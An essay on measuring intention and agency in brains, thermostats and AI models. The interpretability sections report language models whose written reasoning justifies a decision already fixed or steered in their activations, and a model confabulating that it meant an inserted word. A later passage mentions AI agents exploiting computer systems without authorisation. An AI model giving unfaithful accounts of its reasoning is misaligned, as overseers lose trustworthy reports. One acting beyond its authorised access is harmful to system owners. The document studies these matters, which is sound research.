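A motor neuron that runs to an arm muscle passes the tests of prediction and intervention, because it fires before the muscle contracts and stimulating it makes the muscle contract. Nobody thinks the neuron's activity is an intention, because it fails the flexibility test. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are settled plans that guide further thinking about means. A traveller who intends to catch a flight looks for a taxi if her train is cancelled, and stops looking if the airline then cancels the flight. The motor command that would have moved her legs to board the train can't guide her search for a taxi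 or end it when the flight is cancelled.

### Urges and intentions produced by stimulation

In 1991, Itzhak Fried, who later used recordings from single neurons to predict the urge to move, and his colleagues published a study of electrical stimulation in the brain. Thirteen patients with epilepsy had grids of electrodes over the supplementary motor area. Stimulation often moved a limb, but sometimes it produced only an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen. At some of these sites, a stronger current produced the movement.

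The current changed what patients felt and did, which goes beyond prediction. But a person can have an urge to do something without intending to do it. A man at a concert can have a strong urge to cough and still intend not to.

In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the cortex of seven patients during awake brain surgery. Stimulating the right parietal cortex made patients want and intend to move the opposite hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left parietal cortex made them intend to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had actually moved, although electrodes on their muscles detected no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients' limbs and mouths move, but they firmly denied having moved.

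Desmurget and colleagues found that stimulating parietal sites made people report an intention to move, but did not make them move. They also produced movements that people had no experience of intending. This is a problem for validating a brain signal by asking people what they intend, because the activity behind the report may not be the activity that moves the arm. But the sample was small, and a brief current only crudely imitates normal brain activity. A naturally occurring parietal signal might well affect movement.

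### Decisions as they form

In a study published in 2021, Diogo Peixoto and colleagues decoded monkeys' decisions in real time. A monkey watched a cloud of moving dots and had to report which way most of them were going. While it watched, a computer used activity in its motor and premotor cortex to calculate a decision variable, a number whose sign showed which choice the monkey was leaning towards and whose size showed how strongly. When the number reached a preset value, the computer removed the dots and the monkey had to answer.

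The moment-to-moment value predicted the answer much better than the dots alone did. It sometimes changed sign partway through a trial, with the statistical pattern psychologists expect from changes of mind. Peixoto and colleagues also added brief, weak pulses of motion to the dots. Their results suggest that a decision reaches a bound, after which new evidence no longer affects it. Reaching this bound is a measurable counterpart of being settled on something, which distinguishes an intention from an urge or a leaning.

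The pulses changed what the monkeys saw, so the experiment did not directly test whether altering the decoded activity would alter the choice. The monkeys also knew how they would have to respond, so the decoded state could have been a plan for a particular movement. In that case, it would not have persisted if the monkeys had needed a different movement to make the same choice.

Other experiments have separated the goal from the movement. In 2007 John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked people in a scanner to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers, and to hold that decision in mind for several seconds before the numbers appeared. The possible answers then appeared in random positions, so nobody could prepare a movement. The researchers could identify the choice from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during the delay about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per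 cent for guessing.

Maria Alessandra Umiltà and colleagues (2008) trained monkeys to pick up food with ordinary pliers and with reversed pliers, whose tips close when the hand opens. Many neurons in the premotor cortex fired as the tips closed on the food, whether the hand was closing or opening.

Both results are evidence of states that stay the same while the means change, but neither study altered the activity. The evidence of an intention would be much stronger if an experimenter switched the prefrontal pattern from "add" to "subtract" during the delay, and the participant then subtracted whatever numbers appeared and pressed whichever button was correct.

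### Following commands without moving

Doctors already treat some brain signals as evidence of voluntary action in patients who cannot otherwise show it. Adrian Owen and colleagues published the first case in 2006. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the patient as a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a severe brain injury. While scanning her brain, Owen's team asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each instruction increased blood flow in a different set of regions, and the pattern resembled that of healthy volunteers.

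Another explanation is that the word "tennis" triggered the activity automatically. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who follow commands from those who process language but show no sign of following commands. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds, until the patient was told to rest. They also found that sentences that mentioned tennis but gave no instruction did not produce sustained activity in healthy people. This evidence makes an automatic response much less likely, though a test in one patient could not show how often such results occur by chance.

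Clinicians call the condition cognitive motor dissociation. In the largest study of it, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Yelena Bodien and colleagues collected data on 353 adults at six centres, using brain scans, electroencephalography (EEG, which measures scalp voltage) or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25 per cent) followed commands according to at least one of the two methods. An earlier large study had put the figure at about 10 per cent of vegetative patients.

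The 112 patients who could visibly follow commands give the best indication of how many patients these tests miss. Of these, 38 per cent responded on the scan or EEG, according to *Pandora's Box*, a summary of the study. The tests therefore missed more than half of them, perhaps because some were tired or could not keep up the mental effort.

The rate of false positives matters just as much. Suppose it is 5 per cent, a conventional statistical threshold, and that the tests detect 38 per cent of patients who can follow commands. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.38/0.05 = 7.6. If doctors initially put the chance that a patient can follow commands at 20 per cent, a positive result raises it to about 66 per cent. A negative result has a ratio of 0.62/0.95, or about 0.65, and lowers the chance only to 14 per cent, so it is weak evidence that the patient lacks the ability.

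Of the 60 patients who tested positive, 36 (60 per cent) had taken both kinds of test, compared with 34 per cent of the whole sample. Taking a second test makes it more likely that a real ability will be detected, but it also raises the risk of a false positive. If each test had an independent 5 per cent false-positive rate, and all 241 patients had taken both and none could follow a command, about 24 would still have tested positive on at least one. The study found 60, so false positives at that rate could not account for all of them.

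The calculation is reliable only if the 5 per cent figure is accurate. In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues reported that, judging by their EEG, 3 of 16 vegetative patients could follow commands to imagine squeezing a hand or wiggling their toes. Andrew Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2013 and pointed out that recordings made close together resemble one another because the signal drifts. A classifier can therefore appear to distinguish the two tasks by detecting when each recording was made. When they allowed for this, the evidence for the three patients disappeared.

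Some patients provide better evidence than a single score can. Martin Monti and colleagues (2010) asked one man six questions about his life, telling him to imagine tennis for "yes" and his home for "no", or the reverse. His brain activity matched the correct answer to five questions and showed no clear response to the sixth. Five correct guesses in a row would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. An automatic response to the word "tennis" could not explain the result, because he was using imagined tennis for a new purpose, to answer questions. No other result from covert command-following has come closer to passing the flexibility test.

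*Can she hear me?*, an article about the condition's clinical significance, describes such signals as evidence of volitional brain activity. The bridge principle behind that description is unusually secure, because healthy volunteers produce the same signals when they follow an experimenter's instructions, and hardly anyone doubts that they do so voluntarily. But the principle connects the signals only with voluntary mental action, not with free will.

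### Activations are numbers, not voltages

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To look for an intention inside one, researchers have the program save its activations instead of attaching a probe to the chip. Activations are the numbers the program computes for each token at each stage of processing.

In a common 16-bit format, for example, a computer stores the activation 2.1 as

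*0100000000000110*

An activation of 2.1 is stored as 2.09375, the nearest number that the 16-bit format can represent. Sixteen memory cells hold the bits, and the voltages in the cells depend on how the manufacturer built the chip. The same model running on a different chip gives nearly the same activations from different voltages. A researcher who changes an activation from 2.1 to 0 changes the physical state of some cells, so this is a physical intervention, but she chooses and describes it at the level of the program.

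Researchers can repeat the same run of a language model as often as they like and change a single number each time. They can't do the equivalent with a monkey's brain, because nobody can return it to an exact earlier state.

### A rhyme planned in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether the model had chosen the rhyme in advance or looked for one only when it reached the end of the line. They used a second network that breaks the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

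Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they instead added a feature for "green", which does not rhyme, the line ended in "green". In both cases, the earlier words in the line also changed so that it still made sense.

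The features therefore predict the ending, and changing them changes the ending as expected. The model also reached the same planned word in a different way, which shows a modest form of flexibility. The plan can last through the line because the model keeps the activations from the line break in memory and uses them to compute each later word. The planned word depended on the first line, which gave the model a reason, of a sort, to prefer "rabbit" to "carrot".

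This is better evidence for a state that works like an intention than most brain experiments can offer, but the plan to end a line with "rabbit" lasts for only a few words. Because "habit" is active at the same time, the features at the line break may also be closer to options under consideration than to a settled choice. If an intention is defined by what it does, the model seems to have something like one, at least by the end of the line. The standard theory of action also requires an intention to fit with the agent's desires and beliefs, and a planned rhyme is not evidence that the model desires to write poetry.

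### Choices made before the written reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If this reasoning produces their choices, reading it should reveal what a model is about to do and why. Several papers from 2026 examine whether models make the choice before they write the reasoning.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simple decoder for questions with yes-or-no answers. It takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning begins, and averages them separately for cases that ended in "yes" and cases that ended in "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

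*w = average before "yes" − average before "no"*

The score for a new case is the cosine of the angle between its activations, *x*, and this direction. With only two activations, suppose the "yes" average is (3, 1) and the "no" average is (1, 2), so *w* = (2, −1). A new case with activations (2, 0) scores 0.89, which suggests "yes", and one with (1, 3) scores −0.14, which makes "no" more likely. A researcher can calculate how often a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, which would happen half the time by chance. The experiment randomises which answer is labelled A and which B, so that the decoder cannot succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

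*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) divides a model's written reasoning into sentences, which makes it possible to see after which sentence the answer stops changing and how much of the reasoning comes too late to affect it.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models decide whether to call a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. A linear decoder could predict the decision with high confidence from activations before the model produced its answer, and in some cases before its first reasoning token. Pushing the activations along the decoded direction flipped the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and made the reasoning longer. When the decision flipped, the reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

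As with brain signals, prediction alone is weak evidence of an early decision. If a user asks for tomorrow's weather, a decoder might only be detecting that the question is about the weather. To check for this, researchers can test how well the same decoder does with only the wording of the question. They can also train a decoder on randomly assigned labels, as John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, to check that it is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels.

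The intervention is better evidence, at least where it flipped most decisions. Flipping 7 per cent of decisions would mean little unless equally large pushes in random directions flipped far fewer. Even at 79 per cent, the decoded state could be a bias that the model's reasoning usually confirms but sometimes overturns. To test this, a researcher could insert a good reason for the other choice halfway through the reasoning, such as a note that the search engine is out of order. If the encoded choice changed, it would be responding to reasons. If it persisted and the model called the broken tool anyway, it would look more like a fixed disposition.

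Humans also justify choices that they did not reach by reasoning. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive and then, by sleight of hand, gave them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice the swap, and many explained why they had chosen that face. Rationalising an altered decision therefore does not show that a model, or a person, lacks intentions, but it does make the model's written explanation poor evidence of how the decision came about.

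### Asking a model whether it meant what it wrote

An investigator could ask a model about its intentions, but would need to know what the answer depends on. Lindsey tested this at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He asked a model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence about a crooked painting, then replaced its answer with the unrelated word "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to give that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

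Lindsey then repeated the test with the activation pattern for "bread" added to the model's processing before the inserted word. The model now accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model's answer evidently depends partly on whether the earlier activations fit the word, not only on whether the word suits the conversation.

As in Desmurget's experiment, an intervention made the subject claim an action it had not performed. The model claimed the word "bread" as its own, but Lindsey had written it himself. The model's answer did reflect something inside it, but not a decision to write the word. Such reports were also unreliable. In a related experiment, the best models correctly identified an inserted concept only about 20 per cent of the time. A model's statement that it meant to do something therefore deserves some weight only when researchers have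 checked it against the activations.

### Verschure's six capacities

Two papers in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* propose a much broader set of tests. In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, Verschure (2026) treats free will as a set of abilities that a brain or a machine can have to different degrees. He calls the combination Responsible Autonomy. The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* illustrates the capacities with a person who finds a wallet.

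| Capacity | The person with the wallet | Verschure's assessment of current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Pictures the absent owner | Internal representations stay fixed after training |
| Endogenous drive | Needs to get to work | Objectives come from outside |
| Leeway | Could look for a name, take it to a shop or leave it | Options come from human data and random sampling |
| Normative self-governance | Weighs respect for property | Training imposes the norms |
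| Diachronic integrity | Acts on lasting commitments | Longer memory, but no lasting commitment |
| Experiential ownership | Registers the act as her own | Nothing compares intention, action and outcome |

Verschure describes the right-hand column as a diagnosis rather than the result of tests, and some entries are open to challenge. Lindsey's "bread" experiment is weak evidence against the last entry, because the model's answer depended on comparing an output with earlier activations. But Verschure has in mind a comparison with real outcomes, which is much more than the experiment showed.

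The companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026), turns each capacity into a quantity in a model of the brain. Diachronic integrity is the closest to having an intention. Verschure imagines a person going through possible courses of action in steps, while her options narrow towards one, and scores the process as

*integrity = (J / J_max) × (B₀ − B_J) / B₀ × K_J*

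*J* is the number of steps taken, and *J_max* is the maximum possible. *B* measures how evenly her attention is spread over the options, from 0 for a single option to 1 for an equal spread, and *K_J* measures how coherent the process remained. The score is zero if her options became more spread out.

Suppose she starts with four equal options, so *B₀* = 1, and takes six steps out of a possible ten. One option then has 85 per cent of the weight and the others have 5 per cent each, which makes *B_J* about 0.42. With a coherence of 0.9, her score is 0.6 × 0.58 × 0.9, or about 0.31. If she had reached the same point in a single step, her score would have been about 0.05. Verschure regards such shallow deliberation as a sign of impulsiveness. But a woman who sees a child fall into a river and immediately decides to jump in may intend to do so as firmly as anyone can, so the formula seems to measure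 deliberation better than intention.

The Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA) starts from the assumption that a system has no autonomy. For each capacity, an experimenter identifies the mechanism that is supposed to provide it, alters that mechanism, and checks whether the internal quantity and then the decision change as predicted. Good behaviour without the predicted internal change counts as mimicry.

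Two systems might both refuse to reveal a password, one because a filter blocks the output and the other because it weighs the rule against its other aims. Reducing the weight on the rule should change only the second system's decision. Sham interventions, which should have no effect, help guard against false positives. Restoring the mechanism should bring back the original behaviour.

Verschure also predicts that some capacities will fail separately. Removing the weight that a system gives to other agents' interests should abolish normative self-governance but leave ownership intact, as he thinks happens in psychopathy. Making a movement's results differ from what the system expected should abolish ownership but leave normative self-governance intact, as in anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand makes purposeful movements that the patient does not feel in control of. Such specific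 predictions are a strength of the proposal, because a general disruption of the system would affect both capacities and so could not be mistaken for either result.

A system could pass all three tests for an intention and still fail ESRA. One objection to ESRA is that it measures conformity to Verschure's theory rather than autonomy itself. Verschure replies that the six capacities come from the history of debates about free will, and that a system may declare its own mechanism for each. This answers part of the objection, but he still decides some cases by definition. For example, he says that a system pursuing a reward supplied by someone else fails on endogenous drive, however long and adaptive its plans are. An experiment could show where the reward came from, but not whether that matters for agency.

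Nobody has yet run the full suite on any system or built the complete architecture that Verschure specifies. A full test requires access to a system's internal workings. If an experimenter can vary only the inputs and cannot read the mechanism closely enough, the verdict for the capacity being tested is "not identified" rather than a pass or a failure.

Verschure has applied a limited test of this kind to incidents in mid-2026 in which AI agents exploited computer systems without authorisation. He finds the agents deficient in drive, governance and ownership, rates the other three capacities "not identified", and concludes that this confirms the assumption that the agents lack autonomy. This conclusion is too strong for the three capacities he could not identify, because failing to find evidence against an assumption does not confirm it. Researchers could run a stronger test on models whose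 weights are public, since anyone can read and alter their activations. They would first have to find out which activations, if any, perform the functions of the mechanisms in his theory.

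## Can agents be recognised by how well goals predict their behaviour?

Verschure's suite requires an experimenter to alter a system's mechanisms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that an observer could recognise an agent from the outside, by working out which method best predicts its behaviour. An observer who takes what he called the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its composition and the laws of physics. One who takes the intentional stance assumes that the system has beliefs and desires and will act rationally on them. A woman playing chess against a computer could in principle calculate the voltages in its circuits, but she will do much better by assuming that it wants to win and looking for its best move. Dennett held that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, that is enough for the system to have beliefs and desires.

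This can make agency sound like a convenient fiction. Dennett replied in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns" that a pattern in data is real if using it gives a description shorter than a list of the data, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. Suppose a string of 1,000 digits alternates between 0 and 1 except for ten errors. Listing the string takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule takes perhaps 50 bits and locating each error about 10 more, for a total of about 150. Similarly, a goal plus a few mistakes may describe a person's day far more briefly than a list of her movements, and the goal also helps predict what she will do tomorrow.

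### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of model. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent usually picks the best action for some goal and occasionally makes a mistake. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is

*P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)*

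*M_agent* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and *M_device* is that probability averaged over all the rules. The likelihood ratio is *M_agent* divided by *M_device*.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent model by about 940 to 1. They also favoured it when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, because few simple rules would have led the triangle there at all. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds favoured the device model by hundreds of millions to one. The method has only these two categories, so it classed a triangle that moved at random as a device, with a probability of 92 per cent, although neither model predicted its movements well.

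Orseau and colleagues say a thermostat is on a "knife edge", because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The formulas from their grid experiment lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a thermostat heats after each of ten cold readings and after none of ten warm ones. The device model has an unknown probability of heating for each kind of reading. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand, the ten responses to each kind have a probability of 1/11, so *M_device* is 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121.

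The agent model has a single unknown error rate and gives the record a probability of 1/21 if the goal is to keep the room near the setting. An observer might also consider two other goals, making the room as hot as possible or as cold as possible, which fit the record very badly. *M_agent* is then about 1/63, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 0.66. If she considers ten goals and nine fit badly, that probability drops to 0.37. A longer record would favour the agent model, but only because it has one unknown rate and the device model has two.

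The formula therefore compares how well an observer's models of agents and her models of devices predict behaviour. The bridge principle that connects this comparison to agency is Dennett's claim that being an agent just is being predictable in this way. Someone who thinks an agent must also maintain its own body, or have reasons from its own point of view, can accept every number the formula produces and still deny that any of them measures agency.

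### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop anything. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example to criticise the comparison of agents with devices, which considers only what a system actually does. They also point out that when a system has only a couple of possible behaviours, a goal can hardly shorten the description. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions had different effects. The basic test is whether

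*P(policy | do(effects = e₁)) ≠ P(policy | do(effects = e₂))*

where "do" means that an experimenter brings about the effects instead of waiting for them to occur. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can set off to the left or the right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it sets off to the right, and 0.3 if it sets off to the left. If the experimenter then starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that is an agent will start going left once it has had enough trials to find out.

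Kenton and colleagues add further checks to identify the mouse's goal. Its policy also depends on how slippery the ice is, but this dependence should disappear if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, which would show that its position is only a means to getting it. The policy should also stop responding to the cheese's location if the mouse's movements no longer have any effects.

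To run this test on a thermostat, an experimenter could replace the heater with a cooler. The thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the finished policy generally doesn't.

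By the same reasoning, a bacterium that always swims towards sugar might fail the test even if its evolving lineage passed. Barandiaran's definition, however, counts the bacterium itself as an agent. The monkeys that Umiltà trained do better, since they learned to close the reversed pliers by opening their hands. A system may keep its old policy only because it has had no chance to discover that its actions now have different effects, so a failure is harder to interpret than a success.

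### How much a goal improves prediction

Both methods sort systems into agents and non-agents, even if the first attaches a probability to the answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure a matter of degree: how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They represent the goal by a utility function, *U*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the system by a policy that favours actions with high utility:

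*π_β(action | situation) ∝ e^(β × U)*

When *β* is 0, all actions are equally likely. As *β* grows, the policy picks the best action more and more often, and when *β* is negative it prefers bad ones. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever *β* predicts the system best. For a single decision among *n* actions, it is

*MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(action | situation) − ln(1/n)]*

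MacDermott and colleagues calculate this for a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right. Their numbers also apply to a thermostat in a room that is too cold half the time and too warm half the time, because the choice has the same structure. Let the utility be 1 if the thermostat moves the temperature towards the setting and −1 if it doesn't. A thermostat that always responds correctly scores ln 2, or about 0.69. One that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that is stuck on scores 0, because this goal predicts its output no better than a coin toss.

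The stuck thermostat would score 0.69, however, if the observer had asked about the goal of making the room as hot as possible. A thermostat wired backwards also scores 0.69 on the original goal, because the measure counts any consistent effect on the temperature, whether it helps or hinders the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative. The choice of variables also matters, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the outcome. They therefore say that it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

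They interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, so easier goals score lower. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a small grid beside a cliff. When only one square counted as the goal, the best policy scored 37.8. With two to four goal squares, the best policies scored about 17 to 21, because more policies would have done well without aiming at anything. A low score may therefore mean only that the goal was easy, or that the observer didn't think to measure what the system was pursuing.

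A score also holds only for the conditions under which someone observed the system. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a system's mechanisms might avoid some of these problems. Other proposals do this, for example by studying adaptive memristors (circuit elements whose resistance depends on their history) or by measuring how far a system's parts maintain one another.

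### Options that make a difference

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a quantity in 2005 that doesn't mention goals at all. Empowerment measures how much a system's choice of action can affect what happens later:

*empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; S′)*

*A* is the action and *S′* is the later state. *I(A; S′)* is their mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the actions. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity and use it to calculate how much information a telephone line can carry.

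If a robot has four actions that lead to four different squares, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a wall blocks some of its moves so that the four actions lead to only two squares, its empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Noise reduces empowerment further. If the robot can choose between two squares but ends up on the wrong one 10 per cent of the time, its empowerment is 0.53 bits.

A thermostat that can turn a heater on or off, and so make a room warmer or cooler, has an empowerment of 1 bit, even though its wiring allows only one response to any given temperature. Empowerment depends on what would happen if each signal were sent to the heater, regardless of whether the thermostat would ever send it.

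*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), a preprint (released before peer review) dated 31 January, gives two cases in which empowerment should be zero. In one, a system moves from state to state but has only one action available at every step, and its empowerment is 0 bits over one, two or three steps. In the other, a schedule outside the system determines what happens next, and the system's actions have no effect. Empowerment is again 0 if a researcher correctly treats the schedule as part of the surroundings, but a researcher who mistakes it for the system's action will wrongly calculate 1 bit.

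The schedule case matters because a recording may not show which signals are the system's own. It also shows a limit of the measure, because the researcher must decide what counts as an action before calculating anything. Tsiokos distinguishes this kind of control from the existence of a lasting system to exercise it, and does not claim that either establishes goals.

### Choice, effect and predictive asymmetry

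*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, preprint, February 2026) proposes three conditions for agency that researchers can check on a record of what a system did. *S* is the state before an action, *A* is the action and *S′* is the state afterwards. *H* is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity, measured in bits, and a vertical bar means "given".

- *Choice:* *H(A | S) > 0*. The state does not completely determine the action.
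- *Effect:* *I(A; S′ | S) > 0*. The action helps to predict the next state beyond what the earlier state does.
- *Predictive asymmetry:* *ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′)* is not zero. Predicting forwards and inferring backwards leave different amounts of uncertainty.

They found an asymmetry close to zero in a simulated double pendulum, which swings chaotically but takes no actions, and an average of −0.56 in programs trained to control a simulated running robot. They also calculated a quantity *P*, the information that the state and action share with the next state, divided by the total entropy of all three. It was about 0.48 for the pendulum, which has no action to include in the total, and 0.33 for the robot.

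Suppose a Geiger counter beside a weak radioactive source has an even chance of clicking each second, and each click toggles a lamp on or off. If the clicks count as the lamp's actions, nothing about the lamp's state predicts them, so its choice is 1 bit. Given the lamp's current state, whether there was a click determines whether the lamp will be on, so its effect is also 1 bit.

The lamp even meets the third condition. Someone who knows its state and whether there was a click can predict the next state with certainty. But someone who sees only that the lamp is now on can't tell whether it was off and there was a click, or it was already on and there was no click, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The asymmetry is 0 − 1 = −1. *P* is 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or 0.33, the same as for the trained robot.

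This result is not peculiar to lamps. The definition of entropy implies that

*ΔH = H(S′) − H(S) − H(A | S)*

If a system is as unpredictable after each step as before it, the first two terms cancel and the asymmetry equals minus the choice. Such a system automatically meets the third condition if it meets the first. If it has no actions, its asymmetry is zero, so the pendulum's value reveals little about pendulums in particular.

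By contrast, the intentional stance works extremely well on a deterministic chess program, even though the program fails both the choice and effect conditions. The position and the program's memory determine its next move, so *H(A | S) = 0* and there is no choice. The move also can't add to what the state predicts, because the state already determines it. The program's empowerment is also high, since White has 20 possible first moves that lead to 20 different positions, or about 4.3 bits.

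The program would pass if its programmer let a random number decide between equally good moves, or if the researcher left part of its memory out of *S*. The choice condition resembles the incompatibilist's demand for open options, but it is much easier to satisfy because not knowing the full state is enough. Hafez and colleagues verbally define agency as the capacity to act on predictions, and the lamp makes no predictions. Their quantities may still be useful for monitoring. A method using them detected 89 per cent of disturbances to the simulated robot, compared with 44 per cent for a method using only the robot's rewards.

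### Influence and regulation

An intervention can show what is wrong with the lamp, which is that influence runs only one way. If an experimenter makes the counter click, the lamp changes, but if she switches the lamp by hand, the source goes on decaying as before. In their October preprint *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) study influence in both directions. They run a system twice from the same state, flip one bit in one of the runs, and look for later differences. If an observed bit differs between the runs, the intervention transmitted 1 bit to it, and otherwise it transmitted nothing.

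They applied this to cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and update by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. Ten cells served as the candidate agent and 200 as its surroundings, and the two groups followed different rules. Among 2,000 pairs of rules, the candidate had more influence on its surroundings than they had on it in 725 cases, and less in 900. The scores also require a change inside the candidate to persist, and in the other 375 cases they were zero. Strong influence need not serve a purpose, since one simple rule scored well on two-way influence even though it had no task to perform.

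To connect influence with success, LuValle and colleagues analyse a controller that must match a challenge set by a fair coin. Information passes from the challenge to a sensor, then to an action and then to the response. If the response is wrong with a probability *ε* below one half, each of the three links must carry at least

*1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)*

A controller that is right 78.8 per cent of the time therefore needs at least 0.25 bits at every link. This proves that causal information is necessary, provided that the challenge can't reach the response by another route and no fixed response would do better than chance. The lamp's clicks carry no information about conditions in the room, so the lamp could not regulate those conditions in this way.

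The same analysis shows that causal information is not sufficient. With error rates of 10 per cent in the sensor, 5 per cent between sensor and action and 10 per cent in the final step, one controller was right 78.8 per cent of the time. A second controller, identical except that it inverted every action, was right 21.2 per cent of the time. Each of the three links carried the same amount of information in both. The second controller is like the thermostat wired backwards, and measuring information alone cannot distinguish it from the first. An investigator needs a goal to call one a success and the other a failure, and in this experiment the researchers supplied that goal.

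### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

The verdict on the thermostat has depended on how many goals the observer considered, which goal she asked about and whether she included the designers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from four conditions based on Barandiaran's definition, and maintain that nobody can apply any of them without a prior commitment:

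- *A boundary.* A person who uses a stick to feel her way can count the stick as part of herself or as part of her surroundings.
- *A source of action.* Whether a system originates its actions depends on which causal variables the investigator includes.
- *A goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of being a rock.
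- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

A set of these commitments is a reference frame. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and say they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof, but their examples are still persuasive. The lamp is another example, because its empowerment is 1 bit if the clicks count as its actions and 0 if they count as part of its surroundings.

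Agency could be an objective feature of a system even if it depends on an observer's commitments, which Abel and colleagues call arbitrary. It seems absurd that a woman could gain or lose agency because someone else chose different variables, but velocity also depends on a frame of reference and is not a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks forward at 1.5 metres per second on a train moving at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1.5 metres per second relative to her seat and 31.5 relative to the platform. Likewise, once an observer has fixed the situations, the actions and the goal, a working thermostat has an MEG of 0.69 whoever does the calculation.

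The comparison with velocity shows that a quantity can be both relative and measurable. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one of the passenger's velocities into the other, so two observers can check that they are describing the same motion. But nobody has a rule for converting a thermostat's score on one goal into its score on another. Physicists can also find quantities that are the same in all such frames, such as the passenger's acceleration. A comparable result for agency would be a proof that some systems count as agents in every frame that meets a reasonable standard.

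Dennett's criterion could be used to choose between frames, and Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible way to do so. Attributing a goal to the broken thermostat adds nothing to the statement that its output is always 20 degrees, so a frame that does this is poor. Attributing a desire to win to a chess program makes its behaviour far shorter to describe. Agency would then be less arbitrary than it first appeared, though a working thermostat would still be a borderline case. Dennett also accepted that two different interpretations of the same behaviour might predict it equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

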